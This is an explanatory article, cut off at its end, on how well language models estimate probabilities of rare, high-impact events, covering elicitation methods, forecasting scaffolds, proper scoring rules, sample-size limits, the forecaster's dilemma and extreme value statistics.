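# How well language models estimate the probability of rare, high-impact events

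## Rare events, probabilities and language models as forecasters

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It can also answer questions about how likely future events are with a probability, and researchers and companies have used this ability to forecast elections, prices, wars and epidemics. On ordinary questions, the best of these systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts them level or ahead, while Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a team of ten professionals ahead of the ten best bots by a margin that chance could easily explain. It is less clear how reliable they are on rare events, meaning events with a probability below about 5 percent over the period asked about, especially those that would do great harm.

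Small differences between small probabilities can change what a government or company should do. The usual yardstick is expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would cause. Suppose a cyberattack would cause $220 billion in damage, one of the thresholds used in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models. Suppose also that a defence programme costing $500 million a year would halve the chance of the attack. If that chance is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $2.2 billion a year, and the programme reduces it by $1.1 billion, which is more than the programme costs. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $220 million, and the programme reduces it by only $110 million, which is less than the programme costs. The break-even point is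 a chance of about 0.45 percent a year.

The same gap of 0.9 percentage points would hardly matter in the middle of the scale, because the programme pays for itself more than a hundred times over at either 50 or 50.9 percent. Expected loss is a crude guide for disasters, since it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $220 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $2.2 billion, and a cautious government might pay extra to avoid ruin. That would lower the break-even probability, but the decision would still depend on a fraction of a percent.

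### Judging a probability

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. A volcano that has erupted three times in 300 years has a base rate of about 1 percent a year. The base rate depends heavily on which cases count as comparable, and it may be hard to estimate for events with few or no precedents.

Small probabilities can differ tenfold and still look close together as percentages, so statisticians often convert them to log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). With natural logarithms, 50 percent becomes 0, 1 percent becomes −4.6, 0.1 percent becomes −6.9 and one in 10,000 becomes −9.2. The drop from 1 to 0.1 percent subtracts about 2.3, as does each further tenfold drop, while a rise of the same 0.9 percentage points from 50 percent adds less than 0.04.

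Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, a paper on medical statistics, gives the standard illustration: of the patients given a 30 percent chance of an event by a well-calibrated model, 30 percent have it. To check calibration, an evaluator groups forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the event happened in each group. The numbers below are invented.

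| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 31 | 31% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 18 | 9% |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 11 | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 0.6% |

This forecaster is well calibrated down to 2 percent. In the bottom row, the events happened six times as often as forecast. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if the true rate were 0.1 percent, fewer than one in a thousand such records would have six or more events in 1,000. Someone using these forecasts for the cyberattack decision would see 0.1 percent and wrongly reject the programme, since the observed rate of 0.6 percent is above the break-even point.

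Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The forecaster in the table discriminates well, since the observed frequency falls with every step down in the stated probability. *Calibration*, another medical paper, describes an algorithm that ranks patients well but overestimates every patient's risk, so it has good discrimination and poor calibration. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without discriminating at all. Because 66 of the 1,800 events in the table happened, anyone who had given 3.7 percent to all of them would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but would not have identified which events were more likely. A constant forecast like that can even score well when one outcome dominates. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test of models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket,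 compares each model with a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

### Getting a probability out of a model

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, called its verbalised probability. Models can and do give very small numbers. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models for the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe, one killing at least 10 percent of humanity, within 12 months. The median answer was 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000. But the format of the question can prevent such answers. Researchers typically ask for a number from 0 to 100, and a model that replies in whole numbers cannot give an answer between 0 and 1 percent.

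The probabilities that models write also tend to cluster at a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence in each label. It used eight different values over the whole set, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95 percent. These were confidences in labels, not forecasts, and they were in the upper half of the scale. If forecasts cluster in the same way near zero, a model may write 0.01 percent for any very unlikely event, whether the probability is one in 3,000 or one in 100,000.

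Another method is to ask a model the same yes-or-no question many times and calculate the share of yes answers. The answers can vary because language models usually choose their words partly at random. With four runs, the number Merdjanovska and colleagues used, the only possible results are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. Measuring a share as small as one in 10,000 takes far more runs. If a model answers yes once in 10,000 runs on average, a batch of 10,000 will still contain no yes about 37 percent of the time. An evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without a yes to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the share is below one in 10,000.

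Even with unlimited runs, the share of yes answers can differ from the probability the model would give the event. For example, a model that gives an event a 1 percent chance should answer no every time if asked for its best guess. There is some evidence that this difference matters in practice. *BehaviorBench* (2026) had models reproduce how a human population responds in behavioural experiments, either by describing the whole distribution of responses at once or by producing responses one at a time. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human data when they described the distribution.

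The remaining method uses the model's internal probabilities. Before a model produces a word, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment (token) that could come next, so an evaluator can read off the probability of "Yes" directly. The scale is continuous, so it can express one in 10,000 as easily as one in three, without extra runs. The figure is harder to interpret, particularly for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. According to *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), such a model has no well-defined answer probability until it commits to an answer, and once it has put the answer into words, the signal saturates near zero or one. To get a usable reading from one of Google's Gemini models, the researchers had to cut off its reasoning at 90 percent of its length and ask for the answer there.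 *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, found that the probability of the final answer rose at almost the same rate during reasoning whether the answer was right or wrong. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of one in 10,000 after a page of argument for "No", the figure may therefore show only that the model is following its own argument.

Limited access is also an obstacle, since many services that offer commercial models do not return token probabilities. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

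Some researchers combine the methods. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, used as the forecast the average of all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues did something similar digit by digit, which raised the number of distinct values on the film reviews from eight to 630. Averaging gives finer estimates but can inflate very low ones. Suppose a model has a 99 percent chance of writing "0.01 percent" and a 1 percent chance of writing "5 percent". The weighted average is 0.06 percent, six times the answer the model would nearly always give.

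Researchers have not settled which method is best, even for ordinary probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that favour written numbers, others that favour token probabilities, and others that favour agreement among samples, and shows that the best method can depend on the measure used. For a one-in-10,000 event, the written number is in most cases the only option left, because sampling is usually too coarse and token probabilities are often unavailable or hard to interpret.

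### What a forecasting system looks like

Few people who want a serious forecast put one question to a bare model. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the usual product as a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process. He asked a commercial system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system ran several subsidiary agents, cited 212 sources, and estimated 7 percent after five minutes and $8 in fees. At that price, the 10,000 repeated runs discussed above would cost $80,000. A rival system estimated 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster (someone selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) said 5 to 10 percent. The agreement is reassuring but proves little, because nobody will know the outcome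 until 2040.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system in more detail. Several agents research the question independently, each choosing its next search based on what it has found so far, and each gives a probability. The system uses several agents because single runs are unstable and may miss a key fact or rely on the wrong base rate. A supervising agent then reads their reasoning, identifies disagreements, runs further searches to resolve them and produces a combined forecast. Finally, the system adjusts this forecast using Platt scaling, a statistical correction that multiplies the forecast's log odds by a constant and sometimes adds a second constant.

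Other systems vary this method. The one behind the forecasts in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) makes three estimates, from an outside view, an inside view and a contrarian view, averages their log odds, and has the model criticise the result before settling on a number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard that produced the 0.01 percent figure, each model does its own searching and submits probabilities with a short rationale. Combining several forecasts is still common. According to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, a review of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, 86 percent of the winning bot makers in autumn 2025 did so, and winners made about 28 model calls per question, against 7 for the rest.

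The same review found that 38 percent of winners capped their forecasts at a fixed minimum and maximum, probably because one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. When an event's true probability is below the minimum, the cap keeps the forecast too high. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system built and tested on 400 benchmark questions, in which the tool that submits forecasts raises anything below 2 percent to 2 percent. Even if the system's research correctly put an event's chance at one in 10,000, the submitted forecast would be 200 times too high.

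This discussion covers only forecasts of rare events in the world. Estimating how often a model itself produces a rare output is a different task. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) attempt it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using as few as 100 test queries to predict whether a model will reveal dangerous chemical instructions at least once in tens of thousands of queries. Researchers can check such an estimate by running the model more times, but they cannot rerun a year to see how often a pandemic occurs.

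### Too high or too low

Overstating and understating a small probability can cause losses of similar size, but the losses are spread differently over time. In the cyberattack example, if the true chance is 0.1 percent and the model gives 1 percent, the government spends $500 million a year to avert an expected $110 million in losses, wasting $390 million. If the true chance is 1 percent and the model gives 0.1 percent, the government saves $500 million but gives up $1.1 billion in protection, a net loss of $600 million a year on average. The government pays for an overstated risk every year, while understating the risk appears to save money in about 99 years out of 100, until an attack costs $220 billion.

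Overstating small probabilities also makes it harder to compare risks. If a model gives 1 or 2 percent to every remote danger, whether the real chance is one in 100 or one in 10,000, its estimates don't help anyone decide where to spend first. Rounding them all down to nearly zero causes the same problem. Both are forms of tail compression, the loss of distinctions among small probabilities, but the first makes estimates too high and the second makes them too low, so they need opposite corrections. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with failures of the models themselves, links underestimates to missed failures and overestimates to false alarms and misdirected effort. It argues that a measure of accuracy should be able to weigh these harms differently.

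There are signs of both errors. Alur and colleagues report that models hedge toward 50 percent, giving 95 percent to outcomes that are already certain on the grounds that "unexpected things might happen". The same habit would turn a negligible risk into a 5 percent one. As an example of the opposite error, Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. He counts this among a series of forecasts that underestimated AI progress. The series is stronger evidence than the single case, because one in twenty events given a 5 percent chance should happen even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

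## Why forecasts of rare events are hard to score

An evaluator can see whether an event happened but not how probable it was, so one outcome can't show whether a forecast of 1 percent was right. Evaluators usually apply a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, and average the penalties over many questions. Some scoring rules favor inaccurate forecasts. Suppose the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. For an event with a 1 percent chance, a forecast of 1 percent has an expected penalty of 0.0198, while a forecast of zero has an expected penalty of 0.01. Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by giving every unlikely event a probability of zero.

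A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if forecasting the true probability never has a higher expected penalty than any other forecast, and strictly proper if it always has a lower one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest.

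Seismologists have used an improper scoring rule, the parimutuel gambling score, to rank earthquake models. It treats forecasts as bets, so each model's reward depends on the other models' forecasts. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) calculated the results for 10,000 map cells, each with a true earthquake probability of 0.1 percent, when evaluators score every model against a reference forecast of 0.5 percent. A forecast of 0.033 percent, a third of the true probability, came out ahead of the correct forecast 33 percent of the time, while the correct forecast almost never came out ahead.

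### The Brier score and the log score

Two strictly proper rules dominate the scoring of yes-or-no forecasts. In both, lower is better, though some authors reverse the sign.

- Brier score: (p − y)²
- Log score: −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

When an event's true probability is q, a wrong forecast p has a higher expected penalty than a forecast of q. For the Brier score, the difference is (p − q)². For the log score, it is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

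| True probability | Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for overstating a 0.1 percent risk tenfold is less than a hundredth of the penalty for saying 60 percent when the true probability is 50 percent. In the cyberattack example, the same tenfold error wasted $390 million a year. The log score depends on ratios between probabilities, so its penalty for the tenfold error is about a third of its penalty for saying 60 percent instead of 50. It also penalizes understating a 1 percent risk as 0.1 percent twice as heavily as the reverse error.

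Serafini and colleagues point out that the Brier score gives a forecast of zero a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true probability is 0.1 percent, a forecaster who calls the event impossible has a better expected score than one who says 0.21 percent. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that nobody should use the score to choose between forecasts, because it encourages very small or zero probabilities. That goes a little too far, since the true probability still earns the best expected score. The difficulty arises when comparing two wrong forecasts, but evaluators nearly always have to do this in practice. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an evaluator has to pick a rule that suits the purpose.

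Averaging scores over a mixed set of questions makes skill at forecasting rare events even harder to detect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical benchmark with 50 questions at a base rate of 50 percent and 50 at a base rate of 5 percent. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50 percent on all the questions in the first group, for an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but improves the score on the first group from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.1. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) score, although the first would be far more useful to anyone worried about disasters.

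The log score has the opposite weakness, because one event that a forecaster considered very unlikely can decide a whole comparison. A forecaster who gives 0.01 percent to an event that then happens receives a penalty of 9.2 nats, more than a thousand times the expected penalty for the tenfold overstatement in the table. If the forecast was exactly zero, the average penalty becomes infinite.

### Scoring forecasts of quantities

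Many disaster forecasts estimate a number, such as deaths in an epidemic, and give percentiles or a whole distribution. Pinball loss scores one percentile at a time. If x is the forecast for the percentile at level τ (0.99 for the 99th) and y is the outcome, the penalty is τ(y − x) when y is at or above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) when it is below. Suppose a model puts the 99th percentile of deaths at 1,000. If 5,000 people die, the penalty is 0.99 × 4,000 = 3,960. If nobody dies, it is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Because of this asymmetry, the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is a figure that deaths have a 1 percent chance of exceeding.

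The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, scores the whole distribution. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let 1{y ≤ z} equal 1 if the outcome is in fact at most z and 0 otherwise. Then:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

This is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most z?", added up over every possible z. It is also twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles.

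The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up errors in the units of the outcome, so errors in a long tail can affect it greatly. Suppose the correct probability is 0.1 percent that deaths will exceed each threshold between 1 million and 100 million. A forecaster who says 1 percent instead adds an expected penalty of 0.000081 × 99 million, or about 8,000. Saying 60 percent when the correct probability is 50 percent, at every threshold between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, adds only 90. A Brier score at one threshold cannot capture this difference, and *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that switching from Brier to CRPS can reverse the ranking of language models. The models in that study gave five percentiles, the highest being the 90th, so even there they were not asked directly about outcomes with a 1 percent chance.

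### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model gives a 1 percent probability to each of n independent events, and none of them happens. If 1 percent were correct, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power n. That chance falls below 5 percent, the conventional level for rejecting a hypothesis, when n reaches 299. To reject a forecast of 0.1 percent in the same way, n must reach 2,995, and for 0.01 percent it must reach about 30,000. As a rule of thumb, the required n is three divided by the forecast probability.

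These numbers are optimistic because they hold only if no event occurs. If the true probability is 0.1 percent, 299 questions will still produce at least one event about 26 percent of the time. If one event occurs, the evaluator needs about 470 questions to reject a forecast of 1 percent. Detecting the opposite error takes a similar number of questions. If the model says 0.1 percent and the truth is 1 percent, two events in 300 questions are enough to reject the forecast, and at least two will occur about 80 percent of the time.

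Few tests of language models are large enough to score forecasts of rare events well. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors that different models share, scored models on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. Even if every question had concerned a rare event and none had happened, the results would not quite have been enough to rule out a true rate of 0.5 percent.

Deciding between two small probabilities is harder still. Serafini and colleagues also compared the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.033 percent under proper scores, again with 10,000 independent cells. They declared a winner only when a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. When 0.1 percent was correct, the test produced no winner 79 percent of the time under the Brier score and 70 percent under the log score. When 0.033 percent was correct, it produced none about 85 percent of the time under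 either score. The test hardly ever picked the wrong forecast. It was usually inconclusive because the two forecasts imply about ten earthquakes and about three, and counts that small vary a lot by chance.

Forecasts of rare events are harder to score when the questions depend on one another, as questions about world events often do. For example, a set of 300 questions might cover ten regions, with 30 questions for each, and every answer in a region might depend entirely on whether war breaks out there. The evaluator then has only ten independent observations. If each region has a 1 percent chance of war, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of the events will occur, and that result provides almost no evidence about whether 1 percent was too high. If one war does break out, 30 events happen at once instead of the three that the forecasts implied, and a well-calibrated model will appear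 to have badly underestimated the risk.

Dependence between questions also rewards bold guesses. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about American politics in 2025, many of which depended on the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who treated one election result as certain had a better chance of ranking first than one who honestly averaged over both. The incentive is stronger with rare events, because about nine times in ten, a forecaster who rules out all ten wars will beat one who honestly gives each a 1 percent chance. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that one hidden event can't decide every comparison, though this helps less when the event happens once in a century.

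Adding more questions does not fix errors in how outcomes are recorded. Paleka and colleagues report that an automated system for deciding how questions had turned out was wrong 1 to 5 percent of the time. If such a system is wrong 1 percent of the time in both directions, it will record an event with a true probability of 0.1 percent as having happened about 1.1 percent of the time, nearly always by mistake. A forecast of 1.1 percent then has the best expected score, and a forecaster who gives the true probability of 0.1 percent will score worse on average than one who never goes below 1 percent. This may partly explain why so many winning bots cap their forecasts. It also means that a benchmark cannot test probabilities much smaller than its error rate.

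### What calibration error hides

Evaluators often report expected calibration error alongside the scores. They sort the forecasts into bins, usually ten, running from 0 to 10 percent, 10 to 20 percent and so on. In each bin they take the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average forecast in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

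Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total. Some bins can hold far fewer forecasts than others. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, one model's bin from 50 to 60 percent held only three questions. All three resolved yes, which put a meaningless spike in the model's calibration curve.

Calibration error computed with ten bins groups forecasts of one in 10,000 with forecasts of one in 11, which can hide large errors about rare events. Suppose half the questions in this lowest bin have a true probability of 1 percent and half have 9 percent. A forecaster who says 5 percent for all of them overstates half the risks fivefold and understates the rest by nearly half, but has a calibration error near zero because about 5 percent of the events happen. Narrower bins would not reveal the problem, because this forecaster is calibrated but doesn't separate the likelier events from the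 less likely ones. A forecaster who says 9 percent for the 1 percent events and 1 percent for the 9 percent events would also have a ten-bin error near zero, because the average forecast and the observed frequency are still about 5 percent. Narrower bins would reveal these errors, but only if each held enough questions, which brings back the problem of sample size.

Calibration error can also penalise better forecasts. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1 percent is perfectly calibrated. A more discerning forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to each of the other 95. This forecaster has a worse calibration error, because 20 percent of the front-runners win rather than the predicted 10 percent, and none of the others wins. Proper scores,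 where lower is better, rightly favour the discerning forecaster, with an average Brier score of 0.0085 against 0.0099 and an average log score of 0.032 against 0.056.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the disasters that happened does not solve the problem of ordinary questions outweighing rare events, because a low probability estimate can be correct even when the event occurs. Journalists and courts often judge forecasts only by such disasters. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter, and the scientists' acquittal became final only in 2015. In the days before the earthquake, the estimated chance of a magnitude 5.5 event nearby had been around 0.1 percent, and the earthquake does not show that this estimate was wrong.

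Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show what happens when evaluators select cases this way. They simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve whose centre moved from case to case. A "perfect" forecaster knew the centre each time, an "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution of outcomes, and an "extremist" knew the centre but always added 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes to it. The table gives each forecaster's average penalties, and its last column uses a remedy explained below.

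| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst over all cases but the best when only the top 5 percent of outcomes are counted, because that selection excludes all the cases in which predicting an extreme was a mistake. For yes-or-no questions, if only the events that happened are counted, the best possible forecast is always 100 percent. Under this kind of scoring, honest forecasters lose to people who always predict disaster, and they can compete only by exaggerating. This problem is called the forecaster's dilemma.

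The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of the American economy from 1985 to 2011. When they kept only the quarters with high inflation, all four appeared to forecast the current quarter less accurately than a quarter one year ahead. The effect is weaker where outcomes are highly predictable, because a forecaster who knows nearly everything still scores best on the extreme cases, but few disasters are that predictable.

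*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the everyday example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. Managers then ask whether the forecast had warned of such high demand, but on ordinary days nobody checks for false alarms. Alexander's list of AI advances that forecasters underestimated would have the same problem if he chose the cases because they came true. An evaluator can safely group cases by forecast, such as all events to which a model gave less than a 1 percent chance, but not by outcome.

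### Scores that put more weight on the tail

A threshold-weighted score keeps every case but counts some parts of the outcome scale more than others. The usual version adds a weight w(z) to the formula for CRPS:

Threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

To focus on epidemics with more than a million deaths, an evaluator sets the weight to 1 above a million deaths and 0 below. A year with few deaths still counts, because the score penalizes a forecaster who gave a high probability to more than a million. The score remains proper, and the extremist ranks last again, as the last column of the table shows.

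Weighting a score toward outcomes above a threshold discards information about forecasts below it. If the threshold is a million deaths, two forecasts that agree above it get the same score however much they differ below it, although a weight that rises gradually reduces this problem. The weighting may also bring little benefit. In most of the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores were no better than unweighted ones at identifying the better forecast. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps explain this result. When one of two competing distributions is the true one, the most powerful test compares the probabilities that each gave to all the data, which amounts to comparing their unweighted log scores.

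The problem is more serious when no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold. Every term 1{y ≤ z} above the threshold then equals 1, and the score reduces to the sum of (1 − F(z))², the squared probabilities that the forecaster gave to outcomes above each z. The forecaster who gave the least probability to disaster therefore gets the best score, whatever the true risk. Lerch and colleagues saw this in samples of 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, the weighted scores almost stopped identifying the better forecast and more often favoured one whose tail was too thin. Changing the weight cannot fully solve the problem, because no proper score can reliably detect a wrong tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) therefore develops separate checks for calibration in the tail.

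For yes-or-no questions, which have no scale of outcomes to weight, an evaluator can weight the scale of probabilities instead. The simplest way is to tie the score to a single decision. In the cyberattack example, the defence programme is worth buying if the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.45 percent. The evaluator could give a penalty of 0.0045 for a forecast above that level when no attack comes, 0.9955 for a forecast below it when one does, and nothing otherwise. Mistaking 0.1 percent for 1 percent, or the reverse, then raises the expected penalty. Multiplying that increase by the $110 billion the programme would save in an attack gives the yearly loss worked out earlier for each mistake. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes such rules as elementary. They are proper but not strictly proper, because they give the same score to any two forecasts on the same side of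 the threshold, such as 0.5 percent and 90 percent.

Smooth proper rules amount to blends of these elementary ones, with a weight ω(t) for each decision threshold t. The expected cost of forecasting p when the truth is q is then:

B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q) ω(t) dt, taken from q to p

The Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally, so those below 1 percent get only 1 percent of the total weight. The log score's weight at threshold t is 1/(t(1 − t)), which rises steeply near zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which uses the weight (t + ε)^(−α). The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when a forecast is zero. The evaluator chooses the exponent α, which controls how steeply the weight rises near zero and so how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Ignoring the slight effect of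 ε, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate equals that for a tenfold overestimate when α is 1.5, is nearly five times as large when α is 2, and is 100 times as large when α is 3. The paper suggests 1.5 for neutral comparisons and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

The loss also multiplies each case by q^(α − 2), so that a tenfold error counts about equally at one in 100,000 and at one in a billion. The constant ε makes this equality approximate, but the bigger drawback is that the evaluator must know q. For outputs of small language models, the researchers had reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Even so, the reference value for an output with a probability of one in a billion rested on only about four hits. No such reference values exist for wars and pandemics. An evaluator could replace q with the outcome, 0 or 1, in the integral, but doing the same in the multiplier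 fails unless α is 2. For events that didn't happen, the multiplier would be infinite if α is below 2 and zero if α is above 2. A multiplier of zero would leave only the disasters that happened, which brings back the forecaster's dilemma. Base rates fixed in advance could replace q in the multiplier and keep the score proper, but they are least certain for the rarest events.

The choice of α can change which method ranks first. When the researchers compared methods for estimating rare outputs, the less biased of the two leading methods scored better on two of three models at α = 1.5 and tied on the third. At α = 2, the method that tended to overestimate scored best. A ranking under such a rule therefore means little unless the evaluator decides how heavily to penalize underestimates relative to overestimates before seeing the forecasts.

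## Extreme value statistics as a source of tail probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of a great war or pandemic, but statisticians can estimate it by extrapolating from smaller events of the same kind. Their main tool is extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a dataset. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) mentions its use in the Netherlands, where engineers needed dykes high enough for the sea's maximum level, not its average. The sea may rise above any level on record. Counting past cases would give such a level a probability of zero, and a curve fitted to every daily measurement would mostly reflect ordinary days. Statisticians therefore fit a curve to the largest observations alone, and two theorems determine what kind of curve to use.

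### Two limit theorems

In the block maxima method, a statistician divides the record into equal periods, usually years, and keeps the highest value from each. The theorem behind the method assumes independent observations from a single distribution. As the periods get longer, the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, may settle into a fixed form. If it does, and the form is not just a single point, it must be a generalised extreme value distribution. (The central limit theorem is the counterpart for averages, which settle into a bell curve.) *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils*, a paper on catastrophe modelling, gives the formula:

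P(maximum ≤ s) = exp{−[1 + ξ(s − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ is the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(s − μ)/σ]}, and the tail falls off exponentially, or nearly so. If ξ is negative, values have an upper limit. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and eventually follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size divides the probability by 10^(1/ξ).

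*Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* applied this method to death rates from pneumonia and influenza between 1979 and 2011. It estimated a 3 percent chance per year of exceeding the highest rate on record, 12 per 100,000. Simple counting gives the same answer, since the record occurred in one of 33 years. The theory becomes useful for estimating the chance of rates well above the record, for which there are no observations to count.

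Keeping one value per year wastes data, because the second-worst event of a bad year may be larger than the worst event of a quiet one. The alternative is to keep every observation above a high threshold u and study the excesses, the amounts by which those observations exceed it. For the same distributions to which the first theorem applies, the excesses come closer and closer to a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, and the shape ξ is the same as for the maxima:

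P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), or exp(−y/β) when ξ = 0

The scale β depends on the threshold. This formula covers only observations that are already above u, so the statistician multiplies it by the share of all observations that are. If n_u of n observations exceed u, the chance that a new one exceeds some larger value x is:

P(X > x) = (n_u/n) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ)

Both theorems describe limits, but a real threshold is always finite. The formula may not fit if the threshold is too low, and raising it too far leaves few observations.

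### How much depends on the shape

Suppose 5 percent of observations exceed the threshold and the scale is 1. The table gives the chance that a new observation will exceed the threshold by more than 18.

| Shape ξ | Chance of an excess above 18 |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | zero (the largest possible excess is 10) |
| 0 | about 8 in 10 billion |
| 0.1 | about 2 in a million |
| 0.25 | about 5 in 100,000 |
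| 0.5 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 1 | about 26 in 10,000 |

With a shape parameter of 0.5, the probability is 0.05 × (1 + 9)^(−2) = 0.0005. With a shape parameter of 0, it is 0.05 × exp(−18), which is more than 600,000 times smaller.

The shape is also the hardest quantity to estimate, because different shapes give similar distributions near the threshold, where most of the data are. With a scale of 1, 37 percent of exceedances should be more than 1 above the threshold if the shape is 0, and 44 percent if it is 0.5. The usual estimate of the shape ξ from n_u exceedances has a standard error of roughly (1 + ξ)/√n_u. With 1,000 observations, 50 of them above the threshold, and an estimated shape of 0.5, the standard error is 0.21 and a 95 percent interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.92. Even if the scale is known to be exactly 1, the chance that an observation exceeds the threshold by more than 18 could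 then be anywhere from less than one in a million to about two in 1,000.

### Epidemics, wars and terrorist attacks

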